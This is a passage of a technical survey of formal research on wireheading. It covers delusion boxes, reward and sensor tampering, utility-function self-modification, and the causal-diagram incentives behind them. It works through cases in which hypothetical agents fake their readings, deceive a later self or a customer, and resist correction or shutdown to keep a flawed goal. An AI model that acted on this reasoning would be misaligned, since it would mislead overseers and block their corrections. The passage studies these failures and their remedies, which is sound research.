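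The world in which they act consists of an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment contains everything outside the agent that its designers might care about, and it sends out a reading $o^e$ at each step. The delusion box applies a function $d$ to this reading, and the agent receives only the result, $d(o^e)$. The agent writes $d$ itself, since each of its actions is a pair $\langle d, a^e \rangle$, where $d$ is a program for the box and $a^e$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. This is like the warehouse robot being able to send its camera a picture to display with every movement of its arm. At the beginning the box passes readings through unchanged, and the agent does not know that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it explores until it considers a box probable enough for their arguments to hold.

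### Rewards, goals and predictions

The reward-maximizing agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each reading. Its utility is the current reward, and it gives equal weight to each of the next $m$ steps. Let $P$ be its probability that the world contains a delusion box, and $r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. By programming the box to show a reward of 1, the agent gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so it expects at least $P$. If it leaves the box alone, it gets $r$ in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one, so it expects at most $Pr + (1-P)$. Using the box is therefore certain to be better when

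$$P > Pr + 1 - P, \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5 the threshold is 2/3, and with 0.9 it is about 0.91. Exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1, so $P$ will pass the threshold for any $r$ below 1.

Ring and Orseau write that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, and it may well start earlier. The derivation favors honest work by assuming that it earns the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. If honest work instead earns $r$ in both kinds of world and a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing, the agent switches once $P$ exceeds $r$. In the first example, this lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 0.5. If a failed attempt loses no reward, because the ordinary half of the action still goes ahead, the agent switches at any $P$ above zero.

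*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a small version of the problem. The agent moves around a grid, and by visiting one special tile it can alter its sensors so that every later reading contains a reward of about $10^{16}$, far more than it can get without tampering.

Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeking agent's goal as a pattern in its readings, so its utility is reading-based too. The agent gets a utility of 1 when the pattern is complete, and that utility counts half as much for each step it has to wait. Suppose the shortest sequence of readings that satisfies the goal has $n$ steps, while reaching the goal in the inner environment takes $l$ steps. Faking success is then worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-n}$ and achieving it at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent will use the box if $P > 2^{\,n-l}$. If it can fake success in three steps but would need ten to achieve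 it, any probability above 1/128 is enough. If faking saves no time, the threshold is 1 and the argument doesn't show that the agent will use the box.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next reading. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half the weight of the worlds still consistent with its readings, so the agent makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes before it has learned a world $q$, or about 100 if that world started with a weight of $2^{-100}$. It needs fewer mistakes to learn that its world contains some delusion box, because all the worlds with boxes together have more weight than the one it inhabits. Once they make up more than half the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something easy to predict, such as the same reading forever, because it might mispredict the real readings.

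These two agents blind themselves because they have to overwrite their readings to get any utility from the box. The reward-maximizing agent overwrites only its reward reading, so it can still observe the world. Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a drug user who can still reason and perceive.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The inequalities are sound, but they assume that the agent has explored enough to consider the delusion box a real possibility. In several places, Ring and Orseau also work out what an agent would do if it already knew its world, and then expect an agent that has to learn its world to end up doing the same.

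### The agent that seeks knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, which it applies only to the history it will have $m$ steps from now. It tries to minimize the probability of that history by collecting readings that rule out as many programs as possible.

Suppose there are eight equally probable worlds that all contain a box and differ in three yes-or-no facts. Each honest reading reveals one of these facts, so three honest readings leave only one world, and the weight of the history, $\rho(h)$, falls from 1 to 1/8. If the agent instead has the box display three readings it wrote itself, those readings would appear in all eight worlds, so none is ruled out and the weight stays at 1. In general, readings from the box cannot push $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of all worlds with a box, whereas honest readings can push it down towards the weight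 of the true world alone. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently, but they argue this only for the version that already knows its world, and their conclusion allows occasional use.

This argument holds only if the box has no source of randomness, as Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. If the agent could program the box to display random digits, each digit would make the history ten times less probable, and the agent could watch them forever without learning anything. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) distinguishes two reasons why a reading can be hard to predict: the agent may not know which world it is in, or the world itself may be noisy. Agents that seek improbable readings behave like knowledge-seekers in worlds without noise, where only the agent's ignorance can make a reading improbable. The repair is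 to make the utility equal to information gain, the drop in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. Random digits then have no utility, because every hypothesis predicts them equally well. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, showed that such an agent does not count noise as information.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. This recommendation is odd unless people want only knowledge from the agent. A knowledge-seeking warehouse robot would keep its lens clean to learn about the crates, but it would have no reason to ship them. Hibbard objected that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility function is too specialised and looked for a method that would work with goals people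 might choose.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code in the inner environment, where other things can alter it. Each action now has a third part, the code the agent proposes to run next. They also introduce a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 for each step on which its original code is intact.

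Ring and Orseau then consider a special case in which the agent can lose its code in only one way, by turning into a "simpleton" that repeats a single action and sets the box to output 0. The best reward-maximizing agent then acts exactly like the survival agent, because it has programmed the box to deliver a reward of 1 and will receive that reward only while its original code runs. The task the designers attached to the reward no longer affects its behavior. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder time because they need to see threats coming but also need to replace the readings that would show those threats. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before it uses the box.

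The survival agent gains little from the delusion box. Its utility depends on its code, which the box cannot change, and faked readings would hide threats to that code. Ring and Orseau find it "intuitively clear" that the agent will avoid the box, and the proof in the previous section supports them because the agent's utility depends on outcomes. They mention one exception, a world that rewrites any agent that does *not* use the box. Such a world violates the condition that tampering may affect outcomes only through the agent's later choices.

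### Computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard's agent does not keep a weighted list of all programs. It looks for the single program that best explains its history, allowing that program to involve chance:

$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname{argmax}_q \; P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q)$$

The factor $P(h \mid q)$ is higher for programs that fit the history better, and $\rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$ is lower for longer programs. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, gives the readings 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The highest-scoring program is the agent's world model. Its internal variables serve as the hidden state, and the agent averages its utility over their possible histories, as in the first section.

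The agent can't use such a utility function before it has a model, so Hibbard gives it a training period in which it acts only to learn, before switching to its mature goal. In the 2015 book he mentions Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking utility as one that could be used for the training. During this period the agent has to try the delusion box to learn what it does.

The calculation must include the agent's actions, because they determine how much a reading is worth as evidence. A utility function that takes only readings as input must give the same score to a real camera image of an intact crate and to a photograph of one that the warehouse robot taped over the lens. If the history also records the taping, the agent can discount the photograph. Hibbard uses this distinction to reconcile the result with Ring and Orseau's. They considered utility functions defined from readings alone, and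 Hibbard agrees that agents with such functions delude themselves.

Adding actions to the utility function does not by itself prevent tampering. Mennen (2012), in *a utility maximizing varient of aixi*, discusses an earlier proposal to score whole sequences of actions and readings. A designer could then subtract points for actions that look like tampering, but the list of forbidden actions would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any gap in it. Mennen's alternative, which is close to Hibbard's, is a utility function that takes as input the program that the world runs on and the agent's actions, which together determine everything that happens. The agent averages this utility over all programs that fit its readings, giving shorter ones more weight. It therefore uses readings only to work out which world it is in, and a reading that it wrote itself does not help with that.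 Mennen concludes that there is "no danger of the agent wireheading", provided that somebody can write a function that works out everything that happens in an arbitrary program and judges how desirable it is.

### First example: matching a variable that no sensor shows

Hibbard works through two small worlds. The first has three hidden variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each of which is 0 or 1. They change at every step by the rules

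$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. With probability 0.01 at each step, $s$ takes the opposite of the value that its rule prescribes. Without such a disturbance the variables run through a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | $s$ (visible) | $r$ (hidden from both sensors) | $v$ (visible) |
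|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all three are 0, they stay at 0 until the next disturbance. The agent has one sensor for $s$, one for $v$, and a switch. While the switch is on, the sensors show whatever two values the agent picks. This switch is the simplest form of the delusion box. The agent can't influence the hidden variables. At each step it names a value, and it earns 1 if that value equals $r$ and 0 otherwise.

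During training, the agent can infer that the world contains more than its sensors show. The visible pair (1, 0) occurs at steps 1 and 4, but (0, 0) follows it the first time and (1, 1) the second, so a variable the agent cannot see must account for the difference. When the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been if the switch had stayed off. The world's state must therefore have kept advancing while the sensors showed faked values, from which the agent can learn that its readings and the state of the world are different things. Hibbard wrote a short program that tries 1,458 candidate models of the simplest possible form, and only the true rules reproduce the observed cycle.

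Once the agent has this model, its expected utility for a step is the probability that it names the right value. If it believes that $r$ is 1 with probability $p$, it expects $p$ from naming 1 and $1-p$ from naming 0. Its expected utility is therefore highest when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, and its beliefs can stay that certain only if it keeps getting good information.

An agent that has not tampered with its sensors is always right, because the rule $r_t = s_{t-1}$ sets $r$ to the value $s$ had one step ago, which the agent saw. Hibbard's book gives this agent a success rate of 0.99, but by the rules of the example the rate is 1, since the disturbance affects only $s$ and not the copying of $s$ into $r$.

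If the agent turns the switch on for a single step, it misses one value of $s$ and has to calculate it from earlier ones. The calculation is right with probability 0.99, so a moment of self-delusion costs 0.01. Longer spells cost more, because a disturbance that the agent misses also spoils its later calculations. After $n$ steps without honest readings, the agent's chance of naming the right value is

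$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.98^{k}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of unseen steps at which a disturbance would make the present guess wrong. By the rules of the cycle, this applies to four out of every seven unseen steps. The agent is still right 96% of the time after 7 steps, but only 72% of the time after 70 and 51% after 350. An agent that leaves the switch on ends up guessing and earns 0.5 per step.

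### Second example: predicting a variable that the sensor does show

In the second world the agent has a single sensor, which shows a variable $s$ unless the agent fakes the reading. Two other variables form a clock that repeats every four steps. Once per cycle a fair coin toss sets $s$, which then keeps its value for the next three steps. At each step the agent names a value and earns 1 if $s$ has that value at the next step.

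An honest agent that knows the clock can predict $s$ with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess on the step with the coin toss. In the long run it earns

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875$$

per step. If it fakes its sensor permanently, it never learns how any toss came out, so it is right half the time and earns 0.5.

The figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent sees each reading before it names a value for the next step. In the framework at the start of Hibbard's paper, the agent acts first and gets its reading afterwards. It then has to guess twice in each round, because it names its second value before seeing the result of the toss. It earns 0.75, which is still more than 0.5.

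Hibbard concludes that the agent "will not self-delude", which is slightly too strong for this world. The agent needs only one untampered reading per round, taken just after the coin toss. On the other three steps $s$ cannot change, so the agent neither gains nor loses by faking its sensor. As with the 55% camera, tampering does no harm when it destroys only information that the agent would not have used.

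### How far the examples reach

Hibbard acknowledges that the paper's main limitation is that it demonstrates its point "by examples rather than a proof" about some broad class of agents. The general proof for agents with an accurate sensor model fills much of this gap. It covers Hibbard's two worlds, because readings that the agent writes itself are a complete garbling of the honest ones. Hibbard also proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not rewrite its own utility function, which rules out one indirect way of becoming an agent that deludes itself.

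In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over histories, including ones suggested earlier by Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau. They prove that a best policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future make only a small difference to it. Without continuity there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once and gets $1 - 1/t$ for pressing it at step $t$, it should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. The theorem holds whether or not the best policy involves tampering. An ordinary discounted sum of rewards is continuous, and an agent that maximizes it will still use a delusion box.

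Hibbard also observes that an agent has no reason to keep looking at a deterministic world once it has learned how that world works. If the first example had no disturbances, an agent that had learned the cycle could name $r$ correctly forever, even with its sensors switched to fake values. Hibbard answers in the book that our universe is not deterministic, so no agent in it can ever predict everything. That is true of the universe as a whole, but the second example shows that even a random world can have stretches in which the next reading has no value to the agent.

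A limitation remains because the designer has to write down the goal before the agent has a model. In the first example, the designer cannot refer to $r$ by name, so the goal is described as matching the one variable that the sensors don't show. This works because exactly one variable in the learned model fits the description. If none or several did, the agent would fail or have to keep searching. Hibbard imagines more realistic descriptions, such as "John Smith is healthy", which would require the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. The paper assumes that algorithms for this matching exist but doesn't explain how they would work. Hibbard accepts that nobody could write a model-based utility function for a world about which the designer knows nothing, but doubts that the alternatives do better. A reward signal that accurately guides an agent already contains a good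 deal of knowledge about the world, which somebody has to supply.

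## Causal diagrams of tampering with readings, beliefs and goals

Hibbard had to calculate what an agent would lose by faking its readings, and did so for only two small worlds. Causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what, can sometimes settle the question without numbers. Everitt and Hutter use them to work out which parts of its situation an agent has a reason to interfere with. These parts include its sensors, world model, memory and utility function.

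### Paths from a decision to utility

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes for the quantities it tries to maximize, and round chance nodes for everything else. A solid arrow means that one node can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the earlier node's value when it decides. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes, using only the information from these links.

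For the warehouse robot with outcome-based utility, one path leads from the decision about the tape to utility:

$$\text{tape} \to \text{lens} \to \text{picture} \to \text{ship or repair} \to \text{utility}$$

The crate's condition affects both the picture and the utility, but no arrow leads to it from the tape.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define what it means for control over a node $X$ to be one of an agent's means to utility. Let $X_d$ be the value $X$ would take if the agent chose option $d$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the total utility if $X$ took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual choice. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on $X$ if, for some $d$ and under every optimal policy,

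$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

where both expectations take into account what the agent knows when it decides. The incentive exists, in other words, if it would matter to the agent that its decision affected $X$ differently and changed nothing else.

They then prove a path rule for diagrams with one decision. A diagram allows such an incentive on $X$ if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If there is no such path, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect utility, so the decision cannot change utility by changing $X$. If there is a path, they show how to choose probabilities and utilities for which the incentive exists.

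A path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, because whether the incentive exists depends on the probabilities in the particular case. Everitt and Hutter therefore use diagrams only to show that an agent has no reason to tamper. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws them must already know the causal structure. If a robot's designer doesn't know that its arm can reach the camera lens, the diagram will omit that way of tampering.

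The rule can also suggest repairs. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a program picks posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may have a reason to manipulate those opinions. The designers can remove this path by scoring the program on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. *MONA* (2025) applied the rule to a training method that scores each action by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent may have an incentive to control every later state and reward, but under this method the incentive doesn't extend past the current step.

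A path to utility can also run through the agent's own later decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat and whose utility is the user's fitness. The right recommendation depends on how active the user is, which the program can only estimate from a fitness tracker's step count. Better tracker firmware would help the program, because a more accurate count would improve its recommendations. Merely raising the count would not help, because the count affects fitness only through the recommendation. A better estimate of walking distance would not help either if it is computed from the step count, which the program already has.

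Everitt and Hutter turn this into a rule about information for agents that act repeatedly. If every path from a reading to utility passes through at least one of the agent's actions, the agent's only reason to influence the reading is to make it more informative. The picture in the crate example meets this condition because it affects utility only through the choice to ship or repair. Tape makes the picture less informative, so the robot has no reason to apply it. If the robot instead earns utility from pictures of intact crates, the diagram has a second path, from tape to lens to picture to utility, which bypasses the choice about the crate.

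The information rule is quick to apply, but it assumes that the agent acting later has the same goal and an accurate view of what happened earlier. Otherwise, an agent could use a faked reading to steer its later actions.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and Hutter, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, return to their grid world of rocks and diamonds to study tampering with readings. The agent still moves objects by walking into them, and the designer still wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent can now see only four tiles at a time, above and to the right of it. A program computes the reward by counting the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area.

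Two tiles let the agent alter what it sees. Each time it steps on the first, a fake diamond covers one of the four tiles in its view. The second adds fake rocks in the same way. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to parts of a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

The grid contains one real diamond. An agent that pushes it into the goal area and looks at it gets a count of one. An agent that covers its whole view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area gets a count of four. In the diagram, the tampering follows the path

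$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

where $A_1$ is the agent's action, $\Theta^O_2$ the resulting condition of its lens, $O_2$ its view and $R_2$ its reward. No later action lies between the view and the reward, so the information rule doesn't apply. Everitt and Hutter's Claim 6 is that a standard reinforcement learner may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the input to its reward function.

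The agent also uses this view to decide how to move, so the diagram has a second path, from $O_t$ through the next action to a later reward. This path explains why the agent is reluctant to tamper with a sensor it needs for navigation, and why it is less reluctant if the reward function has its own camera. A robot that cares about crates would not gain from covering either camera, but covering the reward function's camera would do it no harm if it never receives that camera's pictures.

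One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and readings. According to Claim 7, if a fixed rule of behavior reliably does the task, some such reward function avoids the problem, because the history shows whether the agent has followed the rule. In the grid, the function could reward the agent only for stepping up once, walking right and then stopping. Everitt and Hutter admit that this is not much use in practice, since a designer who knows the right steps could simply program them. They hope for reward functions that detect when the task is done and leave the agent to work out how to do it.

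### Reward computed from beliefs

The other remedy comes from Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a learned model. The agent keeps a belief state, which summarizes its history of actions and readings, and the reward function uses this belief as its input. When the agent sticks a fake diamond on its lens, its view changes, but its history includes the visit to the special tile, so its belief about the diamonds in the goal area stays the same and the fake brings no reward.

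This requires a belief state that represents real diamonds and not just pictures of them. Everitt and Hutter argue that representing the real diamonds helps even a model whose only task is to predict future readings. The view of the diamonds is clear at the start and can become clear again later, so a model that stopped representing them while the view was blocked would then predict the wrong picture.

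The path rule alone does not prove that the remedy works. Readings still affect beliefs, and beliefs now affect reward, so the diagram still contains a path from the tape to the reward. The incentive disappears because a robot with accurate beliefs takes the tape into account. Suppose that after the warehouse robot has seen the picture, but before it has done anything to the crate, a program gives it a reward equal to its belief that the crate is intact. The average reward is 0.7 with or without the tape, because the robot's expected later belief equals its present one.

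A different reward rule can restore the incentive to tamper even if every belief is accurate. Suppose the program gives a reward of 1 when the robot's belief is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise. With a working camera, the belief reaches that level only after an "intact" picture, so the robot's expected reward is 0.66. With a photograph over the lens, its belief stays at 0.7 and it always gets 1, so it has a reason to avoid finding out about damaged crates. A reward computed from beliefs should therefore be the expected utility under those beliefs, rather than a fixed amount for passing a confidence threshold.

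Everitt and Hutter stress that the reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. In their example, one model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first format would encourage the opposite behavior if the agent switched to the second, even though nothing in the world had changed. In a neural network, the belief state may be a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and an agent could get reward by entering states that the function misinterprets. The readings must also sometimes reveal how the task is going, since a belief cannot contain information that the history lacks.

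### Corrupting the world model or the memory

An agent whose accurate model makes faked readings worthless might corrupt the model instead. The warehouse robot, for example, might tape its lens and change its model so that it treats the picture as accurate. Whether this plan seems worthwhile depends on which model the robot uses to judge it. The corrupted model predicts about 0.955 per crate, compared with 0.70 for the present one.

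Everitt and Hutter therefore have the agent evaluate possible futures with its current model. The calculation uses the beliefs that the current model would form from the predicted actions and readings, not the beliefs the agent will actually hold after its model changes. Corrupting the model therefore gains the agent nothing in itself, though it can still matter indirectly because a corrupted model will lead to different actions later.

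Some agents plan around this indirect effect by predicting that a later self with a different model will act on that model. Others ignore it and plan as if they would go on choosing by their current model. Everitt and Hutter call these agents "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency of a changing agent to undo its own earlier plans. They claim that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its model (Claim 8) and that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

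Memory raises the same problem, since an agent can allow for tape only if it remembers or can detect it. Suppose the warehouse robot covers its lens with a photograph of a damaged crate and then erases its memory of doing so. Its later self trusts the picture and lowers its belief that the crate is intact to about 0.206. It therefore repairs every crate and gets 0.60, compared with 0.834 with a working camera. The missing information accounts for 0.134 of the 0.234 loss. The other 0.10 arises because the photograph leads the robot to repair, when shipping would be the better choice without information.

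If the robot uses a photograph of an intact crate and forgets doing so, its later self ships everything and gets 0.70. Neither photograph helps, and by the imitation argument no other photograph could, because the later self is only applying some policy to a garbled signal. But if a program computed the robot's reward from whatever the robot ends up believing, the photograph of an intact crate would earn about 0.955 per crate, more than the 0.834 from honest work, so the robot would have a reason to deceive its later self.

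An agent that ignores changes to itself may fail to protect its memory. Suppose someone else has covered the lens with the photograph of a damaged crate, and the robot has noticed. If it remembers this, it will ship every crate and get 0.70, but if it forgets, it will repair every crate and get 0.60. A robot that takes changes to itself into account when planning would give up as much as 0.10 per crate to keep the memory, while one that ignores them would give up nothing, because it plans as if it would remember anyway.

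Hibbard discusses agents that store their history in the environment, where other things can change it. He reports the conclusion that such agents cannot in general be certain whether this has happened. He considers it more realistic for an agent to have a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor alter, and a larger vulnerable one. The robot could then keep its record of tampering in the secure memory. Even without that record, if the robot knew that it habitually taped its lens, it would have reason to distrust the picture.

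### Rewriting the utility function

An agent might also change what it wants and leave its sensors and beliefs alone. The robot could adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the value 1. It would then have no reason to prefer shipping or repairing, and if it tossed a coin for each crate, it would get 0.65 by its original function. The change is therefore a mistake if the robot judges the future by its original function, although it would be attractive by the new one.

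Everitt and Hutter credit Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, with what may be the first solution. At time $k$, the agent evaluates all later states with the reward function it has at time $k$. Writing $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force at time $t$, the two objectives are

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

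An agent can increase the sum on the left by changing future reward functions. In the sum on the right, the function $\Theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent acts, so the agent can change the sum only through the states $S_t$.

Hibbard's Proposition 4 reaches a similar conclusion for agents that can replace their whole policy. After each history $h$, such a policy selects an action and also the policy that will choose next. The value of a policy $\pi$ that selects action $a'$ and successor $\pi'$ is

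$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha')$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant discount between 0 and 1. Note that $u$ stays the same whatever the successor is. Suppose that the best policy $\pi^*$ replaced itself with a strictly better one. The replacement would have to do better than $\pi^*$ after at least one possible reading. But $\pi^*$ already selects the best available action and successor after every reading, so this is impossible. The agent therefore keeps its utility function.

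The proposition assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its world model, because it learns the model from its history and doesn't need to choose it as a self-modification. He notes that the agent couldn't evaluate a better model by forecasting, because it would have to make the forecast with the model it already has.

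Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a stronger result and show how it depends on the way an agent evaluates its future. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Current or future | Makes itself easy to satisfy |
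| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | Avoids harmful changes and resists correction |

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. For a hedonistic agent this is the best possible move, with a total value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. A realistic agent predicts that after the change it would have no reason to play well, so it expects fewer wins and doesn't type the command. An ignorant agent assumes it will carry on as before whether or not it types the command, so for any given chess move it values the two options equally.

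Hibbard's proposition shows only that some best policy never modifies itself. Even ignorant agents have such a policy, though they may also have best policies that lead them to harm themselves. The 2016 theorem covers every best policy of a realistic agent, including one that breaks ties at random. Any policy such an agent switches to will still choose the best actions by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The theorem assumes that self-modifications don't directly affect the agent's readings or its utility.

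Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not stop the chess agent from altering the chessboard program to report a win, which would change the input to the utility function but not the function itself. An agent whose utility is a reported win can protect that utility function perfectly and still fake the report. To avoid both kinds of tampering, an agent therefore needs a utility function about outcomes as well as a realistic way of planning.

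An agent may also have an outside reason to change its goal. If others can inspect its reward function, for example, it might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and Hutter exclude such cases by assuming that the function is private. They also assume that it doesn't reward changes to itself and that it carries no information about how the world works. Without this last assumption, an agent might tamper with the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

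### Resistance to correction

An agent that protects its utility function will protect a wrong one too. Everitt and Hutter show this in the version of their grid world where the agent can change its reward function. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks. A person on one of the tiles corrects the function if the agent passes them. An agent that plans around changes to itself avoids the person and gathers rocks, because after the correction it would no longer pursue the rocks it now wants. An agent that ignores such changes doesn't avoid the person, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

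An agent that ignores possible changes to its reward function when planning is easier to correct. However, Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, note that such an agent has no incentive to keep hackers away from its reward function, while one that plans around changes does. The agent that ignores changes is still not fully correctable, because correcting it does not correct any helper agents it has built. It would let its designers convert it into an agent that plans around changes, but an agent that plans around changes would resist the reverse conversion.

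The training method may determine which kind of agent a designer gets. In their later paper, Everitt and Hutter cite analyses of two standard algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA learns how good an action is given what the agent actually does next, and some variants may naturally plan around changes. Q-learning rates an action as if the best action will follow, so it may ignore them.

An agent's resistance to change can also affect its learning. Everitt and colleagues warn that if a designer intends an agent's utility function to change as the agent learns what people want, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring if it currently estimates that exploration lowers its expected utility.

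An agent that values real outcomes resists correction to protect its goal, and giving it a reading-based goal instead does not avoid this problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a reward maximizer that can rewire its reward signal to deliver more than any genuine reward, or switch itself off and receive nothing from then on. Its best policy is to rewire the signal whenever it can, whatever it believes about the world. It then has a reason to resist shutdown, and it resists correction to protect its faked reward.

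Another approach makes the intended goal part of the hidden state. Everitt and Hutter describe "direct learning" agents, which try to maximize the reward function the user intends and treat the user's corrections as evidence about it. The corrections then affect reward only through the agent's later actions, so the information rule applies to them as it does to a camera picture. Under assumptions like those for the reward function, the agent's only reason to influence the corrections is to make them more informative (Claim 4). In the grid world, the agent goes to the person as soon as possible if it knows their correction is trustworthy.

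Wanting better information can lead the agent to cause harm, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. The designer must also supply a sensor model for the user, which gives the probability of each correction for each goal the user might have. The agent cannot learn this model from data alone because it never observes the intended reward. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative and keep pursuing the wrong goal.

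## Cases where less information is better or costs nothing

The diagrams and the proof before them apply to an agent that uses no resources to get its readings, reasons without error and is the only one watching its sensors. When one of these assumptions fails, an agent with outcome-based utility can do better with less information. Even then, it may have no reason to tamper, because it can often avoid the harm by ignoring the reading or not looking.

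### Ties, costs and side effects

The warehouse robot loses nothing if its 55% camera stops working, because it ships every crate whatever the camera shows. If the quickest way past a shelf scratched the camera's lens, the robot would go that way. The proof therefore doesn't show that an agent will avoid damaging a sensor it doesn't currently use, even if people rely on that sensor.

Sensors also use money, time and energy, and Ahmed and Salow stress that Good's theorem excludes all such costs. The 90% camera adds 0.134 per crate, so the robot should switch it off if running it costs 0.15. The second 90% camera adds only 0.009, so the robot should switch that one off at a much smaller running cost. Covering the lens with a photograph would not help, because the camera would still use power.

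Blinding a sensor can also have a useful side effect. Suppose the camera needs a lamp whose heat lowers the value of every crate by 0.2. With the lamp on, the robot gets 0.834 − 0.2 = 0.634 per crate, and with the lamp off it gets 0.70, so it removes the bulb. It does this to keep the goods cool, and what the blinded camera shows makes no difference to it. It would give up as much as 0.134 per crate for a cold lamp that let it see again.

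### When somebody else sees the readings

An agent can gain by faking a reading if other people act on it. Suppose the customer who sees the robot's pictures on a screen pays a bonus worth 0.5 for every crate that looks intact. With an untouched camera, the robot gets 0.834 from its own decisions and 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.33 in bonuses, or 1.164 in total. With a photograph over the lens, it gets 0.70 + 0.5 = 1.20, so it fakes the picture. If it could keep the real picture for itself and send the photograph only to the customer's screen, it would get 1.334, and a bonus of any size would make faking worthwhile. The proof covers only the agent's own information, so an agent that values real outcomes may still deceive others.

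The robot and the customer want different things, but *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an assistant that wants exactly what a human wants must sometimes degrade the human's readings. In the paper's games, a human and an AI assistant share one reward function, though only the human knows its details. Each sees only part of the world, and the assistant's actions can affect what the human sees.

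They call an assistant's action $\hat a$ "observation-interfering" if some other action $a$ has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a strictly more informative signal, meaning that the signal under $\hat a$ is a garbling of the signal under $a$, and not the other way round. Requiring equal effects excludes cases like the hot lamp, where the agent blocks a view for some other purpose.

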